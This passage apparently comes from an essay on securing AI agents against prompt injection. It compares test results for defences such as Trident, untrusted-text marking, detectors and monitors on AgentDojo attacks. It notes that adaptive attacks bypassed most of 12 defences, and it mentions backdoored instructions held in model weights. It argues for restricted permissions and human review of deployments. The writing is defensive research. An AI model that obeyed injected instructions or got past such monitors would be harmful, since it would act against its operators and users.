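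In the *Trident* tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 AgentDojo attacks without any added defence. It completed 86.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 82.4% when Trident protected it. In small tests on real models, Aljumaily and colleagues found that marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped Qwen2.5-7B from obeying any of the attacks, while their strictest monitor alone let 7.7% through. With a smaller model, marking and detection let 12% through, while the monitor let through only 1.3%.

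These attacks were fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt succeed much more often. Aljumaily and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Even the fixed attacks succeeded against the undefended Sonnet 4.5 in 12.9% of runs when the plan depended on untrusted content.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that robust models reduce the burden on other defences, and objects only to relying on them alone. This seems right, particularly for backdoors, because training a model to ignore hostile text in a README does not remove instructions already in its weights. Permissions limit the damage a model can do, and the model's quality largely determines how much it does within that limit. An agent that only summarises bug reports needs few permissions, so restricting them can provide most of the protection. If an agent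 writes and deploys code, the operator can lower the limit by removing its permission to deploy and having a person review and deploy each change.
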